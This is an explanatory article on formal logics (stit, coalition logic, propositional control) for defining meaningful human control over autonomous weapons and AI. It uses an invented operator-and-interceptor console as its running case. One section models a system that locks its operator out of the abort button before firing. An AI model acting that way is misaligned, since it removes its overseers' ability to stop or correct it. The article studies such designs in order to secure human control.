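# Formal accounts of meaningful human control over the outcomes of autonomous systems

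## What it means to ask whether a human controls an outcome

Meaningful human control is a standard that campaigners, diplomats and philosophers apply to machines that act without step-by-step human direction. It began in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets using their own sensors and software, and has since spread to medicine, driverless cars and artificial intelligence generally. The standard requires some person to control what such a machine does or brings about, but what kind of control is much less clear. Logicians and philosophers, mostly without weapons in mind, have precisely defined several candidates, such as the power to guarantee a result, the power to prevent it, and knowing how to use either power.

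### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered policy in April 2013 with *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by the British non-governmental organisation Article 36. A minister had recently assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had held that an unmanned aircraft could lawfully fire on the basis of its own sensor data, with no human authorising the shot, if its controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Some human always sets the parameters of a mission, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. Article 36 therefore asked for *meaningful* control over *individual attacks*, with three requirements. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reason for suggesting a particular target,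 the mission's objectives and the weapon's effects. A positive human action must start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcomes.

In a background paper for a United Nations meeting, Article 36 (2016) presented "meaningful human control" as a way to structure debate rather than settle it, with "meaningful" as a deliberate placeholder. It derived the phrase from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, and that a person who presses a "fire" button in response to a computer prompt, without understanding what is going on, does not have substantive control. The required level of control lies somewhere above that, and "meaningful" marks the threshold. When critics called the word vague, Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave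 the same question open.

The philosopher Nathan Wood, in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026), credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36 and criticizes the early papers for giving only a passing account of what it requires. He adds that some versions implicitly ban any fully autonomous use. The UN's expert group has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which also needs a definition.

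### Why a human in the loop leaves the question open

Engineers and soldiers often describe human involvement by the person's position relative to the system's decision loop. In Wood's terms, a human is *in the loop* if she has a direct part in the system's decisions, and *on the loop* if the system runs without her input but she can override it at any time. An *off-the-loop* system is one that nobody can guide or override once it is operating.

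A person can be in the loop for every action a system takes without controlling the outcome. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gives the case of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. No shot happens without her, but whatever switches on the light determines the shots. More information does not automatically fix this. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that a human may have to decide entirely on input from automated functions that she cannot evaluate independently, which leaves her no basis for disagreeing with it, however much data she has.

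Wood argues that a person can control a system while being out of the loop altogether, and compares an autonomous weapon to a thermostat. Someone who sets a thermostat to 72°F controls the heating all day without touching it again. Likewise, a commander who fixes a weapon's targeting parameters and area of operation beforehand can make it an extension of her will. Existing weapons already work somewhat like this. A sensor-fused munition searches an area that the commander has chosen and strikes the first object that matches, say, the heat signature of a combat vehicle's engine. Article 36 points out that a tractor or a school bus might match too. It argues that limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time can preserve control, because the commander can then know what else is at risk, and that control decreases as the area and time grow. The disagreement with Wood is partly about how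 much advance constraint is enough, which can't be settled by asking whether a human is in the loop.

### Control over what?

Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), list "Meaningful human control over what?" first among the matters still to negotiate. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also raised this question in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. It observed that people were using the phrase for control over weapon systems, their critical functions (roughly, choosing and attacking targets) and individual attacks, often without saying which.

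This section distinguishes control over a machine's behaviour, over a decision, and over an outcome in the world. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), which is about military robots, defines meaningful human control in terms of behaviour: an operator directly oversees a system's actions and can intervene in them. The United States prefers to speak of human *judgment* over the use of force, which concerns the decision. The reason, according to *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020), is that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon and still approve its recommended strikes by reflex, and so exercise little or no judgment. Article 36 (2014) includes outcomes when it describes an existing expectation that humans control when, where and how weapons are used and also "their effects". Roff and Moyes likewise treat technology as a tool for turning a user's intent into outcomes.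 *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) goes furthest towards outcomes and defines control as setting and getting goals, which does not require a *thing* that one has control over.

A person can control a system's behaviour without controlling the outcome, or have some control over the outcome without controlling the system. A gunner whose weapon obeys every command yet keeps missing controls its behaviour but has little control over what happens to the target. A commander who evacuates a village before an attack gains some control over civilian deaths, whatever the weapon then does. In Wood's example, a smart thermostat keeps his office at what *he* perceives as 72°F. He wears a thick sweater on the day a colleague with a medical condition visits, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague falls ill. Wood insists that he controlled the thermostat throughout and merely forgot a duty.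 He seems right about the thermostat. Whether he also controlled the colleague's falling ill, which he could have prevented but neither intended nor foresaw, depends on a definition of control that the example does not contain.

### An operator and an interceptor

We can test definitions one at a time on a smaller, invented case. A human operator, *o*, sits at the console of an autonomous interceptor, the system *s*. She chooses *continue* or *abort*. At the same moment, the system chooses *fire* or *hold*. Neither has any sign of the other's choice. A strike occurs only if she continues and the system fires.

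| | System fires | System holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator continues** | Strike | No strike |
| **Operator aborts** | No strike | No strike |

The table idealises the system by assuming that the abort button never fails and that an interceptor that fires after "continue" never misses. It also treats the system as an agent with choices, which is contested. Article 36 warns against sliding into treating machines as legal agents, and Wood holds that such systems execute processes and make no decisions in a meaningful sense. In the logic, though, an "agent" is anything whose behaviour could go more than one way and makes a difference to the result. Calling the interceptor an agent does not imply that it deliberates or deserves blame.

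The table supports two opposite answers to whether the operator controls the occurrence of a strike. One could say that she does, since she can stop a strike with a single press, or that she does not, since nothing she can press will produce a strike if the system holds.

### Models, possible worlds and three operators

Logicians describe cases like this with a *model*, a description of a situation complete enough that every sentence in some limited vocabulary is true or false in it. A model of the console lists the agents, each agent's choices, and the outcome of every combination of choices. Each combination is a *possible world*, one complete way for things to go. The console has four: continue/fire, continue/hold, abort/fire and abort/hold. Let *p* stand for "a strike occurs". Then *p* is true in continue/fire and false in the other three worlds, where its negation, ¬*p*, is true.

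Three operators then allow statements that go beyond what happens in a single world.

- ◊*p* ("possibly *p*") is true when *p* holds in at least one of the worlds still open.
- □*p* ("necessarily *p*") is true when *p* holds in all the worlds still open. In that case *p* is *settled*, and nothing anyone does now can change it.
- K<sub>o</sub>*p* ("the operator knows that *p*") is true in a world when *p* holds in every world that the operator cannot tell apart from that one.

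Before anyone has chosen, all four worlds are open. A strike can occur (◊*p* is true) and can fail to occur (◊¬*p* is true). Neither outcome is settled, so □*p* is false.

What the operator knows depends on what she can see. Suppose she sees which button she has pressed but not what the system is doing. If she continues and the system fires, *p* is true, but she cannot rule out continue/hold, where *p* is false. So K<sub>o</sub>*p* is false, meaning that at the moment of her choice she does not know that a strike occurs. If she aborts, she cannot tell abort/fire from abort/hold, but there is no strike in either world, so K<sub>o</sub>¬*p* is true. Knowledge in this sense always implies truth, because the actual world is one of those she cannot rule out.

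The operators □ and K<sub>o</sub> both require a proposition to be true throughout a set of worlds, but they range over different sets. Suppose we change the case so that the system's software has already fixed on either firing or holding before the operator sits down, and has in fact fixed on holding. Only continue/hold and abort/hold are still open, so no strike can occur whichever button the operator presses, and □¬*p* is true. But she can't see this. For all she knows, the software has fixed on firing, so K<sub>o</sub>□¬*p* is false. "A strike might occur" is therefore correct as a report of her information but false as a statement about what can still happen.

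A formal definition is useful mainly because it removes an ambiguity in ordinary language. "Might", "can" and "control" can refer either to what is possible or to what somebody knows, and anyone writing a formula has to choose the operator for one or the other. The formalism does not determine which reading a policy should adopt, but it prevents two people from agreeing on a sentence while meaning different things by it. That is useful in a negotiation, though perhaps not to negotiators who benefit from the ambiguity.

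### Several notions and no agreed definition

There are, if anything, too many exact notions. Naumov and Tao (2023), who work on logics of responsibility, distinguish two approaches. Under the first, a person is responsible for an outcome if she could have prevented it. Under the second, she is responsible if she made it unavoidable. In the world where the operator continues, the system fires and a strike occurs, the operator could have prevented the strike by aborting, but she did not make it unavoidable, because the system might have held. She is therefore responsible under the first approach but not under the second.

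Other definitions concern the powers that agents have before the event. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) uses a logic in which a group of agents can enforce a property if it has a strategy that guarantees the property whatever the other agents do. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey studies what he calls shutdown games, in which an AI system is guaranteed not to harm its human overseer if the system is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. The console table assumes something like obedience, since abort always works, but it doesn't include whether the operator is vigilant. The ResQu model replaces the yes-or-no question with a quantitative estimate of how meaningful the human's involvement is, on the premise that control requires some causal responsibility for outcomes.

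As of October 2026, no published paper appears to define *meaningful human control*, under that name, in a modal, stit, coalition, strategic or epistemic logic. (Stit, or "sees to it that", logic describes what agents' choices guarantee.) This is hard to confirm, and a definition may exist under another title. The philosophical account closest to a logical form requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), its originators express this requirement as conditionals about how the system would have behaved had the reasons been different.

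The closest thing to a full formalisation is *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), which uses the theory of computation to examine when having a human in the loop amounts to genuine and meaningful control. It treats the system as an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, query an outside source and continue with the answer. The human is the outside source. A query to her counts as "real" only if the computation can branch there and end in more than one output, and her power to stop the machine does not count as an output. If there are no real queries, she is doing *trivial monitoring*. If there is exactly one and her answer is the final output, she is performing an *endpoint action*. If there is more than one, with no limit fixed in advance, the arrangement is an *involved interaction*. For example, a driver using a route planner is a trivial monitor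 if she can only take or ignore a single proposed route. She performs an endpoint action if she picks from a menu of routes, and has an involved interaction if she says "I want to visit my sibling" and then answers a series of questions. Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it gives human judgment more influence, although it makes the process harder to predict and explain.

Under this classification, the operator at the console is a trivial monitor because she can only let the process run or stop it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that stopping a machine may be a crucial safety role. But their definition is based on differences in what the machine computes. For anyone underneath the interceptor, the difference that matters is whether there is a strike, and the operator decides that every time she presses the abort button.

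## Guaranteeing an outcome by one's choice: stit logic

Stit logic defines what it means for an agent to guarantee an outcome. Its central formula, [i stit]φ, means that agent *i* sees to it that φ, in the sense that her present choice guarantees φ whatever everyone else does. The operator at the console can guarantee that a strike does not happen, but cannot guarantee that it does. Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and other philosophers developed the logic in the late twentieth century, and *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) builds a theory of blame and praise on it. The basic version has no names for actions and describes what an agent does only by the futures that her choice rules out.

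### Moments, histories and choices

Stit logic represents time as a tree of *moments*. Each moment has only one past, because what has happened can no longer change, but it may have many futures. A *history* is a complete path through the tree, and many histories can pass through the same moment. A sentence is therefore true or false at a moment m along a history h, written m/h. For example, "A strike occurs" may be true at a moment along one history and false at the same moment along another.

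A model also gives each agent a set of *choice cells* at each moment. The cells divide the histories through that moment into non-overlapping groups, one for each thing the agent can do. By acting, she confines the future to one cell, but she usually can't determine which history in that cell comes about. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (Lyon and van Berkel, 2024) gives the example of someone who decides to go to a concert. She excludes every future in which she stays at home, but her friends may or may not join her.

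The console example needs only one moment, with four histories through it, which are the four possible worlds of the earlier model. The operator's *continue* cell contains continue/fire and continue/hold, and her *abort* cell contains abort/fire and abort/hold. The system's *fire* cell contains continue/fire and abort/fire, and its *hold* cell contains continue/hold and abort/hold. A cell need not represent a conscious decision, since Ramírez Abarca counts raising one's arm without thinking about it as an available choice.

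The worlds still open at a moment are now the histories through it, so □φ (φ is settled) is true at m/h when φ is true at m along *every* history through m. For example, if today is Tuesday, that is settled, because no combination of choices can make it another day.

### Two ways of seeing to it

The simpler stit operator takes its name from the logician Brian Chellas, who proposed a forerunner of it in 1969:

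- [i stit]φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m along every history in the cell that *i* chooses on h.

Under this definition, every agent oddly sees to everything that is settled, such as the fact that today is Tuesday. This is because whatever is settled is true along every history, and so along every history in every cell.

This matters for a theory of control. Suppose the operator presses *continue* in the earlier variant of the console, where it is already settled that the software will hold. No history in her cell contains a strike, so [o stit]¬*p* is true. Under the Chellas operator, she therefore counts as guaranteeing that there is no strike, although she pressed the button that permits one and her choice made no difference.

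The *deliberative* operator removes this false credit by adding a condition:

- [i dstit]φ is true at m/h when [i stit]φ is true there and φ is false at m along at least one history through m.

The added condition requires that φ was not already settled, meaning that φ fails on some history. That history must lie in another of *i*'s cells, because φ holds throughout the one she chose. So she had another choice under which φ might have failed. In the variant with the fixed software, [o dstit]¬*p* is false whichever button *o* presses, as it should be.

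Belnap and Perloff, in *In the realm of agents*, credit the deliberative stit operator to Franz von Kutschera and, independently, to John Horty. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, applied it to action, omission, ability and obligation. The name goes back to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate only about what could be otherwise, and does not imply that the agent acted deliberately. The deliberative and Chellas operators can each be defined from the other: [i dstit]φ is equivalent to [i stit]φ ∧ ¬□φ, and [i stit]φ is equivalent to [i dstit]φ ∨ □φ (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007, *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*). One can therefore calculate with the Chellas operator, which obeys simpler rules, and add the condition ¬□φ when the question is about control.

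### Settling whether something happens

People who care about control often care more about who decides *whether* there is a strike than about who ensures a particular outcome. The deliberative operator can define this. An agent *i* *settles whether p* when [i dstit]*p* ∨ [i dstit]¬*p* is true, which means that both *p* and ¬*p* were possible and her choice guarantees one of them.

The philosopher Helen Steward gives a similar notion a central place in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). She holds that to act is to settle something that nothing had settled beforehand, in the first instance how one's own body moves. There could therefore be no actions in a world where the past fixed everything. The formal definition has a similar consequence, because in a tree that never branches every truth is already settled and there is nothing left for an agent to settle.

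The two accounts differ over who can settle matters. Steward requires an agent to have at least a rudimentary mind, which she thinks many animals have. The formal definition requires only choice cells, and it applies to outcomes well beyond the agent's body. The interceptor can therefore settle, in the formal sense but presumably not in Steward's, whether there is a strike. Someone who agrees with Steward can still use the logic if she reads statements about what the system settles as statements about which futures its behaviour excludes.

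### The console, history by history

Neither a strike nor its absence is settled at the console, so the Chellas and deliberative operators do not differ on either one. The table shows the results.

| History | Strike? | The operator sees to | The system sees to | Who settles whether there is a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue/fire | Yes | Neither *p* nor ¬*p* | Neither *p* nor ¬*p* | Neither agent alone |
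| Continue/hold | No | Neither *p* nor ¬*p* | ¬*p* | The system |
| Abort/fire | No | ¬*p* | Neither *p* nor ¬*p* | The operator |
| Abort/hold | No | ¬*p* | ¬*p* | Each of them |

On abort/fire, the operator's cell contains abort/fire and abort/hold. Neither has a strike, but a strike was possible, so she sees to it that there is none. On abort/hold, the system also sees to it that there is no strike, and either choice alone would have been enough.

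Only the first row contains a strike, and neither agent individually sees to it, because the operator's cell also contains continue/hold and the system's cell also contains abort/fire. Ramírez Abarca gets the same pattern from a reworked scene of *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which old Fyodor is badly hurt only if two men both choose to fight him. When both do, their choices together guarantee that he is hurt, but neither man has individually seen to it.

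On continue/fire, the operator has still *refrained* from preventing the strike. According to an analysis that goes back to the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, an agent can refrain only from what she is able to do. As Ramírez Abarca remarks, a person who does not fly to the moon this second has not refrained from doing so, since she couldn't. The operator was able to prevent the strike and did not, so ¬[o stit]¬*p* ∧ ◊[o stit]¬*p* is true. She also sees to her own refraining, because on every history in her *continue* cell she fails to guarantee that there is no strike, and on the histories in her other cell she does guarantee it. The logic thus distinguishes causing a strike from letting one go ahead, without referring to what she wanted or believed.

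### What each agent is able to guarantee

An agent i has *causal ability* with respect to φ, written ◊[i stit]φ, when some choice open to her guarantees φ. Khaitovich (2022) points out in *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* that causal ability does not depend on the agent's mental attitudes. The agent need not want φ, know which choice guarantees it, or be aware that she has that choice.

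The table shows that the operator can guarantee that there is no strike but cannot guarantee that there is one. In some history she sees to it that there is no strike, so ◊[o stit]¬*p* is true. There is no history in which she sees to it that there is a strike, so ◊[o stit]*p* is false. The same is true of the system, which can always hold but cannot make the operator continue.

These formulas have the same truth value along every history through the moment, because they depend only on which choices are available. So ◊[o stit]¬*p* is true even on continue/fire, after she has pressed the wrong button. Ramírez Abarca suggests putting such statements in the past tense, as in "she *was* able to prevent the strike."

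Causal ability has the same weakness as the Chellas operator. When the software is already set to hold, ◊[o stit]¬*p* is true because nobody can bring about a strike. A definition of control should therefore also require that φ could have been false, which gives ◊[i stit]φ ∧ ◊¬φ. This is equivalent to ◊[i dstit]φ.

Now suppose the software has fixed on *firing*. The only open histories are continue/fire and abort/fire, and each of the operator's cells contains just one of them. *Continue* guarantees a strike and *abort* guarantees that there is none, so either choice settles the outcome. Her button and the wiring are the same as before, but the system no longer has an alternative. In the original case she lacks the power to produce a strike only because the system might hold. This gives some support to Wood's comparison of an autonomous weapon with a thermostat, at least for weapons whose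 response is settled once the commander has set them. She may not know, however, that she has this power.

### The main axioms

The logician Ming Xu gave a complete set of axioms for the Chellas operator. *Complete* means that they suffice to derive every formula that is true in all models of this kind. Apart from ordinary propositional logic, the main principles are these:

- **Success:** [i stit]φ → φ. If an agent sees to it that φ, then φ is true.
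- **Consequence:** [i stit] (φ → ψ) → ([i stit]φ → [i stit]ψ). An agent sees to whatever follows from the things she sees to.
- **Positive choice:** [i stit]φ → [i stit][i stit]φ. If an agent guarantees φ, she also guarantees that she guarantees it.
- **Negative choice:** ¬[i stit]φ → [i stit]¬[i stit]φ. If an agent's choice does not guarantee φ, then its not doing so is itself a result of her choice.
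- **Settledness:** □φ → [i stit]φ. Every agent sees to whatever is settled.
- **Independence:** (◊[o stit]φ ∧ ◊[s stit]ψ) → ◊([o stit]φ ∧ [s stit]ψ). If the operator can guarantee φ and the system can guarantee ψ, then it is possible that both do so at once. A similar axiom covers any larger number of agents.

The operator □ obeys its own versions of the first four, but the deliberative operator does not obey all of them. If the human operator aborts, she deliberatively sees to it that there is no strike. "There is no strike" implies "either there is a strike or there isn't", but she does not deliberatively see to the latter, because it would be true whatever she did. This restriction seems right for a notion of control, though it makes the deliberative operator more awkward to reason with.

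Computers can do this reasoning. Lyon and van Berkel give a procedure that takes any formula of a richer stit logic, with obligations added, and returns either a proof or a model in which the formula fails. But deciding whether a formula is true in some model is hard in general. Balbiani and colleagues showed that this problem is NEXPTIME-complete once there are at least two agents, which means roughly that the worst cases take time exponential in the length of the formula or worse. Checking a formula against one given model is much easier, and for the console it only requires reading down a table with four rows.

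### Cards, darts and the word "can"

One objection to defining an ability with ◊ is that abilities do not obey the same formal rules as possibilities, as Anthony Kenny argued in *Human abilities and dynamic modalities* (1976).

Kenny concluded that ability is not a kind of possibility at all, because it seems to violate two principles about possibility. The first is that whatever happens is possible (φ → ◊φ). People can do something without having the ability to do it, as when a hopeless darts player hits the bull once in her life. The second is that if φ-or-ψ is possible, then φ is possible or ψ is possible. Someone drawing from a shuffled pack is able to draw a card that is red or black, but she does not seem able to draw a red one, nor able to draw a black one. A standard modal logic can do without the first principle but not the second, which holds whenever "possibly" means "in at least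 one accessible world".

Mark Brown replied in 1988 that ability can still be explained in terms of possible worlds, by requiring a *set* of worlds in all of which the agent succeeds. She may draw red or black in every world in the set without drawing red in all of them or black in all of them. Horty and Belnap get much the same result from ◊[i stit]φ. The ◊ obeys all the ordinary rules, and the result comes from the stit operator, which requires success along every history in a cell. When the bad darts player hits the bull, ◊*hit* is true. But her throw also left open histories on which she missed, so she did not see to the hit, and nothing shows that she could have. This also explains why people hesitate over such cases, since "she can hit the bull" could mean either ◊*hit* or ◊[i stit]*hit*.

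The console example parallels the card case. If the operator continues, she guarantees that *either there is a strike or the system holds*, but she cannot guarantee either outcome on its own.

The stit reply works for the darts but is weaker for the cards, because it assumes that drawing a card is a single choice and that the colour is still open when she makes it. If the shuffled pack instead lies face down in a fan, the colour of every card is already settled, and she has 52 choices, 26 of which guarantee a red card. So ◊[i stit]*red* is true. If she still seems unable to draw a red card, that must be because she doesn't know which choice to make, which causal ability was never meant to cover. Part of Kenny's objection therefore still stands, as a demand for that knowledge.

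Stit ability may also be too strict. A very good golfer occasionally misses a short putt, so on this definition she is unable to sink one. Many other things people ordinarily say they can do would fail in the same way. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016), in *Agentive Modals*, propose a different test, on which someone can do a thing if some action is practically available to her such that, if she tries to do that action, she does the thing. The golfer may pass this test, because "if she tried, she would" does not obviously require success on every open future. This is probably closer to what "can" means in English. For a weapon, though, it is reasonable to begin with the stricter notion, since a commander who asks whether the operator can stop a strike wants to know when pressing *abort* would not work. But no real abort button satisfies the stricter notion. If a button fails once in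 a million presses, there is a history on which the operator aborts and the strike occurs anyway, so ◊[o stit]¬*p* is false, just as it would be if the button weren't connected to anything.

### Independence, and a machine that locks its operator out

The independence axiom corresponds to the condition on models that, whichever cell you pick for each agent at a moment, at least one history lies in all of the chosen cells. Khaitovich explains that this means no agent can perform an action that would deprive others of their available choices. Rong and Ding (2025), in *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems*, describe independence as stit theory's "signature thesis", though Chellas's original operator came without it.

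The independence condition limits what one agent can make another do. Suppose the operator sees to it that the system sees to it that φ, and take any history h through the moment. By independence, the operator's chosen cell overlaps the system cell that contains h. On any history in the overlap, the system sees to it that φ, so φ is true throughout that system cell, including on h. Since h could be any history through the moment, φ is settled. One agent can therefore make another, choosing at the same moment, guarantee φ only if φ would be true whatever they chose.

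This means that, in a model with a single moment, pressing *abort* does not make the system hold fire. The system may still fire, and the abort command then prevents the strike in some other way, perhaps by diverting the interceptor. The operator has some control over the outcome but none over the system's behaviour. Policies that require an operator to intervene in what a system does must therefore be modelled with at least two moments, so that her command comes first and narrows the system's later choices.

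The same problem arises in the other direction. Suppose the system has a third option, which is to lock the console and fire.

| | System fires | System holds | System locks and fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator continues** | Strike | No strike | Strike |
| **Operator aborts** | No strike | No strike | ? |

The last cell cannot be left empty, even though the operator cannot abort at a locked console. Independence requires that if *abort* is one of her choices and *lock and fire* is one of the system's, some history contains both. The modeller can comply by describing her choice as *pressing* the abort button, which she can do at a locked console, and writing "Strike" in the last cell. But pressing the button then no longer guarantees that there is no strike, so ◊[o stit]¬*p* is false. ◊[s stit]*p* is now true, because locking and firing produces a strike whatever she presses. The operator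 loses her causal ability merely because the system has this option, even on histories where the system doesn't use it.

A stit model can therefore still represent lockout, but independence rules out a model in which she has a working abort option and the system can take it away at the same instant. This restriction seems sensible when the choices are simultaneous and neither agent has any sign of the other's. It is less natural when agents compete for the same thing. Either of two people can take the last chair in a room, but they can't both take it, so a stit model has to give each of them the choice of *trying* to take it.

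A machine will usually lock its operator out before she tries to intervene, so the model should show the lockout as an earlier move. At the first moment, the system chooses between *lock* and *leave open*, and the operator has nothing to choose. If the system leaves the console open, the next moment is the original console with its four histories. If it locks the console, the next moment has only two histories, one where the system fires and one where it holds. Both are in a single cell for the operator, because she again has nothing to choose. Ramírez Abarca's Karamazov model has the same structure, since a woman's decision to go to a ball or to the family's house determines which choices two men face afterwards.

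Independence holds at every moment of this model, because a single cell containing all the histories overlaps with any other cell. But the operator's abilities differ from one moment to the next. At the open console she can guarantee that there is no strike. At the locked one she cannot, and the system can guarantee that there is. With an operator X for "at the next moment", which Rong and Ding use to formalise legal powers, the system's power at the first moment is

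◊[s stit]X¬◊[o stit]¬*p*

In words, the system has a choice which guarantees that, at the next moment, the operator will be unable to prevent a strike. It has no choice at the first moment that guarantees the strike itself, because stit logic has a further rule, *no choice between undivided histories*. Under this rule, if two histories have not yet divided at some later moment, no agent can choose between them now (van Berkel and Lyon 2019, *Cut-free Calculi and Relational Semantics for Temporal STIT Logics*). The two histories in which the console is locked divide only when the system fires or holds, so the system needs one choice to lock the console and another to fire.

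An inspector who tests the abort button while the console is open will correctly find that the operator can prevent a strike. But she can do so only because the system left the console open, and at the first moment she had no choice that could make the system leave it open. Giving her an abort button at the first moment helps only if it works even when she presses it just as the system locks the console. The designers have to decide what happens in that case, and their decision determines what goes in the cell with the question mark.

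## Forcing, blocking and two-way control: coalition logic and propositional control

When the operator continues and the interceptor fires, neither alone has seen to it that a strike occurs, but together they have. Coalition logic covers the powers agents have together as well as alone. Pauly (1999) outlined it in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, and *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games* (Pauly, 2002) supplied axioms and a proof that they are complete.

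### What a coalition can force

Pauly attaches a game to every state, meaning a table that gives a result for each combination of the agents' actions. The console table is one such game. He points out that listing the states each agent can bring about is not enough to describe power when agents act at the same time. If one agent can bring about one state and a second agent a different one, the lists don't determine what happens when both try.

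Agents in a game can often narrow down the outcome, though they can rarely choose it exactly. A coalition is *effective* for a set of outcomes if its members have a joint action that keeps the outcome in that set, whatever everyone else does. An *effectivity function* E maps each coalition C to E(C), the collection of sets for which C is effective. Pauly's formula [C]φ, read "C can guarantee φ", is true when the set of outcomes in which φ holds belongs to E(C).

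Effectivity functions come from the study of voting, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) illustrates them with the Treaty of Rome. From 1958 to 1973, the Council of the European Economic Community needed 12 votes out of 17 to adopt a proposal from the Commission. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. No country could carry or block a proposal alone, so each was effective only for the set containing both outcomes, and so had no power by itself. France and Germany together could block a proposal, because the others had only nine votes. Luxembourg was in the loop for every such decision but had no control over the outcome, because its vote never changed any coalition's power. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so the votes in favour could never total exactly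 11 without Luxembourg's.

At the console, the coalitions are effective for these sets:

- E({o}) contains {no strike} and {strike, no strike}. Aborting gives the first, and continuing gives the second.
- E({s}) contains the same two sets, which the system gets by holding and by firing.
- E({o, s}) contains {strike}, {no strike} and {strike, no strike}.
- E(∅), for the coalition with no members, contains only {strike, no strike}.

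So [o]¬*p* and [s]¬*p* are true, [o]*p* and [s]*p* are false, and [o, s]*p* is true.

For a single agent, this is the causal ability of stit logic. For a larger coalition, stit logic treats the overlap of its members' chosen cells as the coalition's choice. The formula [C]φ then corresponds to ◊[C stit]φ or, since Pauly's outcomes are states that come after the choice, to ◊[C stit]Xφ. Coalition logic has no formula for what an agent is actually doing. It can express that the operator was able to prevent the strike, but not that she refrained from preventing it. However, reasoning is easier in coalition logic than in stit logic. Pauly showed that deciding whether a formula is true in some model is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows only polynomially with the length of the formula.

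### Rules for dividing up power

Write N for the coalition of all the agents, ⊤ for a sentence that is always true and ⊥ for a contradiction. Besides ordinary propositional logic, coalition logic has these principles:

- **Safety:** [C]⊤. Every coalition can guarantee what is true in any case.
- **Liveness:** ¬[C]⊥. No coalition can guarantee a contradiction.
- **Maximality:** ¬[∅]¬φ → [N]φ. If φ is not already ruled out, all the agents together can bring it about.
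- **Superadditivity:** ([C]φ ∧ [D]ψ) → [C ∪ D] (φ ∧ ψ), provided that C and D have no members in common.
- **Monotonicity:** if φ implies ψ, then [C]φ implies [C]ψ.

Superadditivity explains how the operator and the system have a joint power that neither has alone. Let *c* stand for "the operator continues" and *f* for "the system fires", so that *p* is equivalent to *c* ∧ *f*. The operator can guarantee *c* and the system can guarantee *f*. Since they are different agents, they can do both at once, which gives [o, s] (*c* ∧ *f*). The coalitions must have no members in common, because the operator can guarantee *c* and can also guarantee ¬*c*, but not both together.

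The operator lost her guarantee against a strike as soon as the system had the option to lock the console and fire. In general, two coalitions with no members in common cannot hold opposing guarantees, because superadditivity would then let them jointly guarantee a contradiction, which liveness forbids. No machine can therefore meet a specification that guarantees the operator a working abort button and also guarantees a self-defence mode in which the weapon can always strike. Jamroga (2015), in *Logical Methods for Specification and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems*, gives a theorem that also includes the converse. If an effectivity function meets six conditions, including the principles above, some game has exactly that distribution of powers. In principle, a designer could start from the powers each party ought to have and look for a table of buttons and responses that delivers them.

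But taking a power away from the machine does not automatically give the human the opposite power. In Jamroga's example, two robots stand at a carriage on a circular track. They push with equal force in opposite directions, so the carriage stays where it is if both push or both wait, and otherwise moves. Together they can keep it still, but neither robot alone can guarantee that it stays or that it moves. If we rewire the console the same way, so that a strike occurs exactly when the operator's signal matches the system's, the system cannot force a strike and the operator cannot prevent one.

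### Owning variables

Coalition logic takes powers as given. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2014) builds on van der Hoek and Wooldridge's earlier *logic of propositional control*, which derives powers from ownership. A situation consists of variables that are each true or false, and every variable belongs to exactly one agent, who alone can set it. At the console, the operator owns *c* and the system owns *f*.

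The basic formula, ◊<sub>C</sub>φ, means that the members of C can set their own variables so that φ is true *while everything else stays as it is*. It describes what they can do given what the others are in fact doing. van der Hoek and colleagues then define control:

controls(C, φ) = ◊<sub>C</sub>φ ∧ ◊<sub>C</sub>¬φ

A coalition controls φ if it can make φ true and can also make φ false. No coalition therefore controls a tautology, and the deliberative stit operator likewise excludes tautologies. A coalition controls a single variable exactly when it owns that variable.

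A strike occurs when *c*, which the operator owns, and *f*, which the system owns, are both true. If *f* is true, the operator can cause a strike by setting *c* to true or prevent it by setting *c* to false, so controls(o, *c* ∧ *f*) is true. If *f* is false, there is no strike whatever she does with *c*, so she does not control whether one occurs. Her control therefore depends on the value of *f* and not on the current value of *c*. Van der Hoek and colleagues note the same pattern in general terms, observing that an agent can control a conjunction while owning only one of its parts, because the other part "happens" to be true.

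Grossi, Lorini and Schwarzentruber (2013), in *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms*, translate the logic of propositional control into group stit. In the console case, holding everything fixed except the operator's variable means staying inside the system's chosen cell. So ◊<sub>o</sub>φ amounts to ¬[s stit]¬φ, and the operator controls whether there is a strike exactly when the system's choice guarantees neither a strike nor the absence of one.

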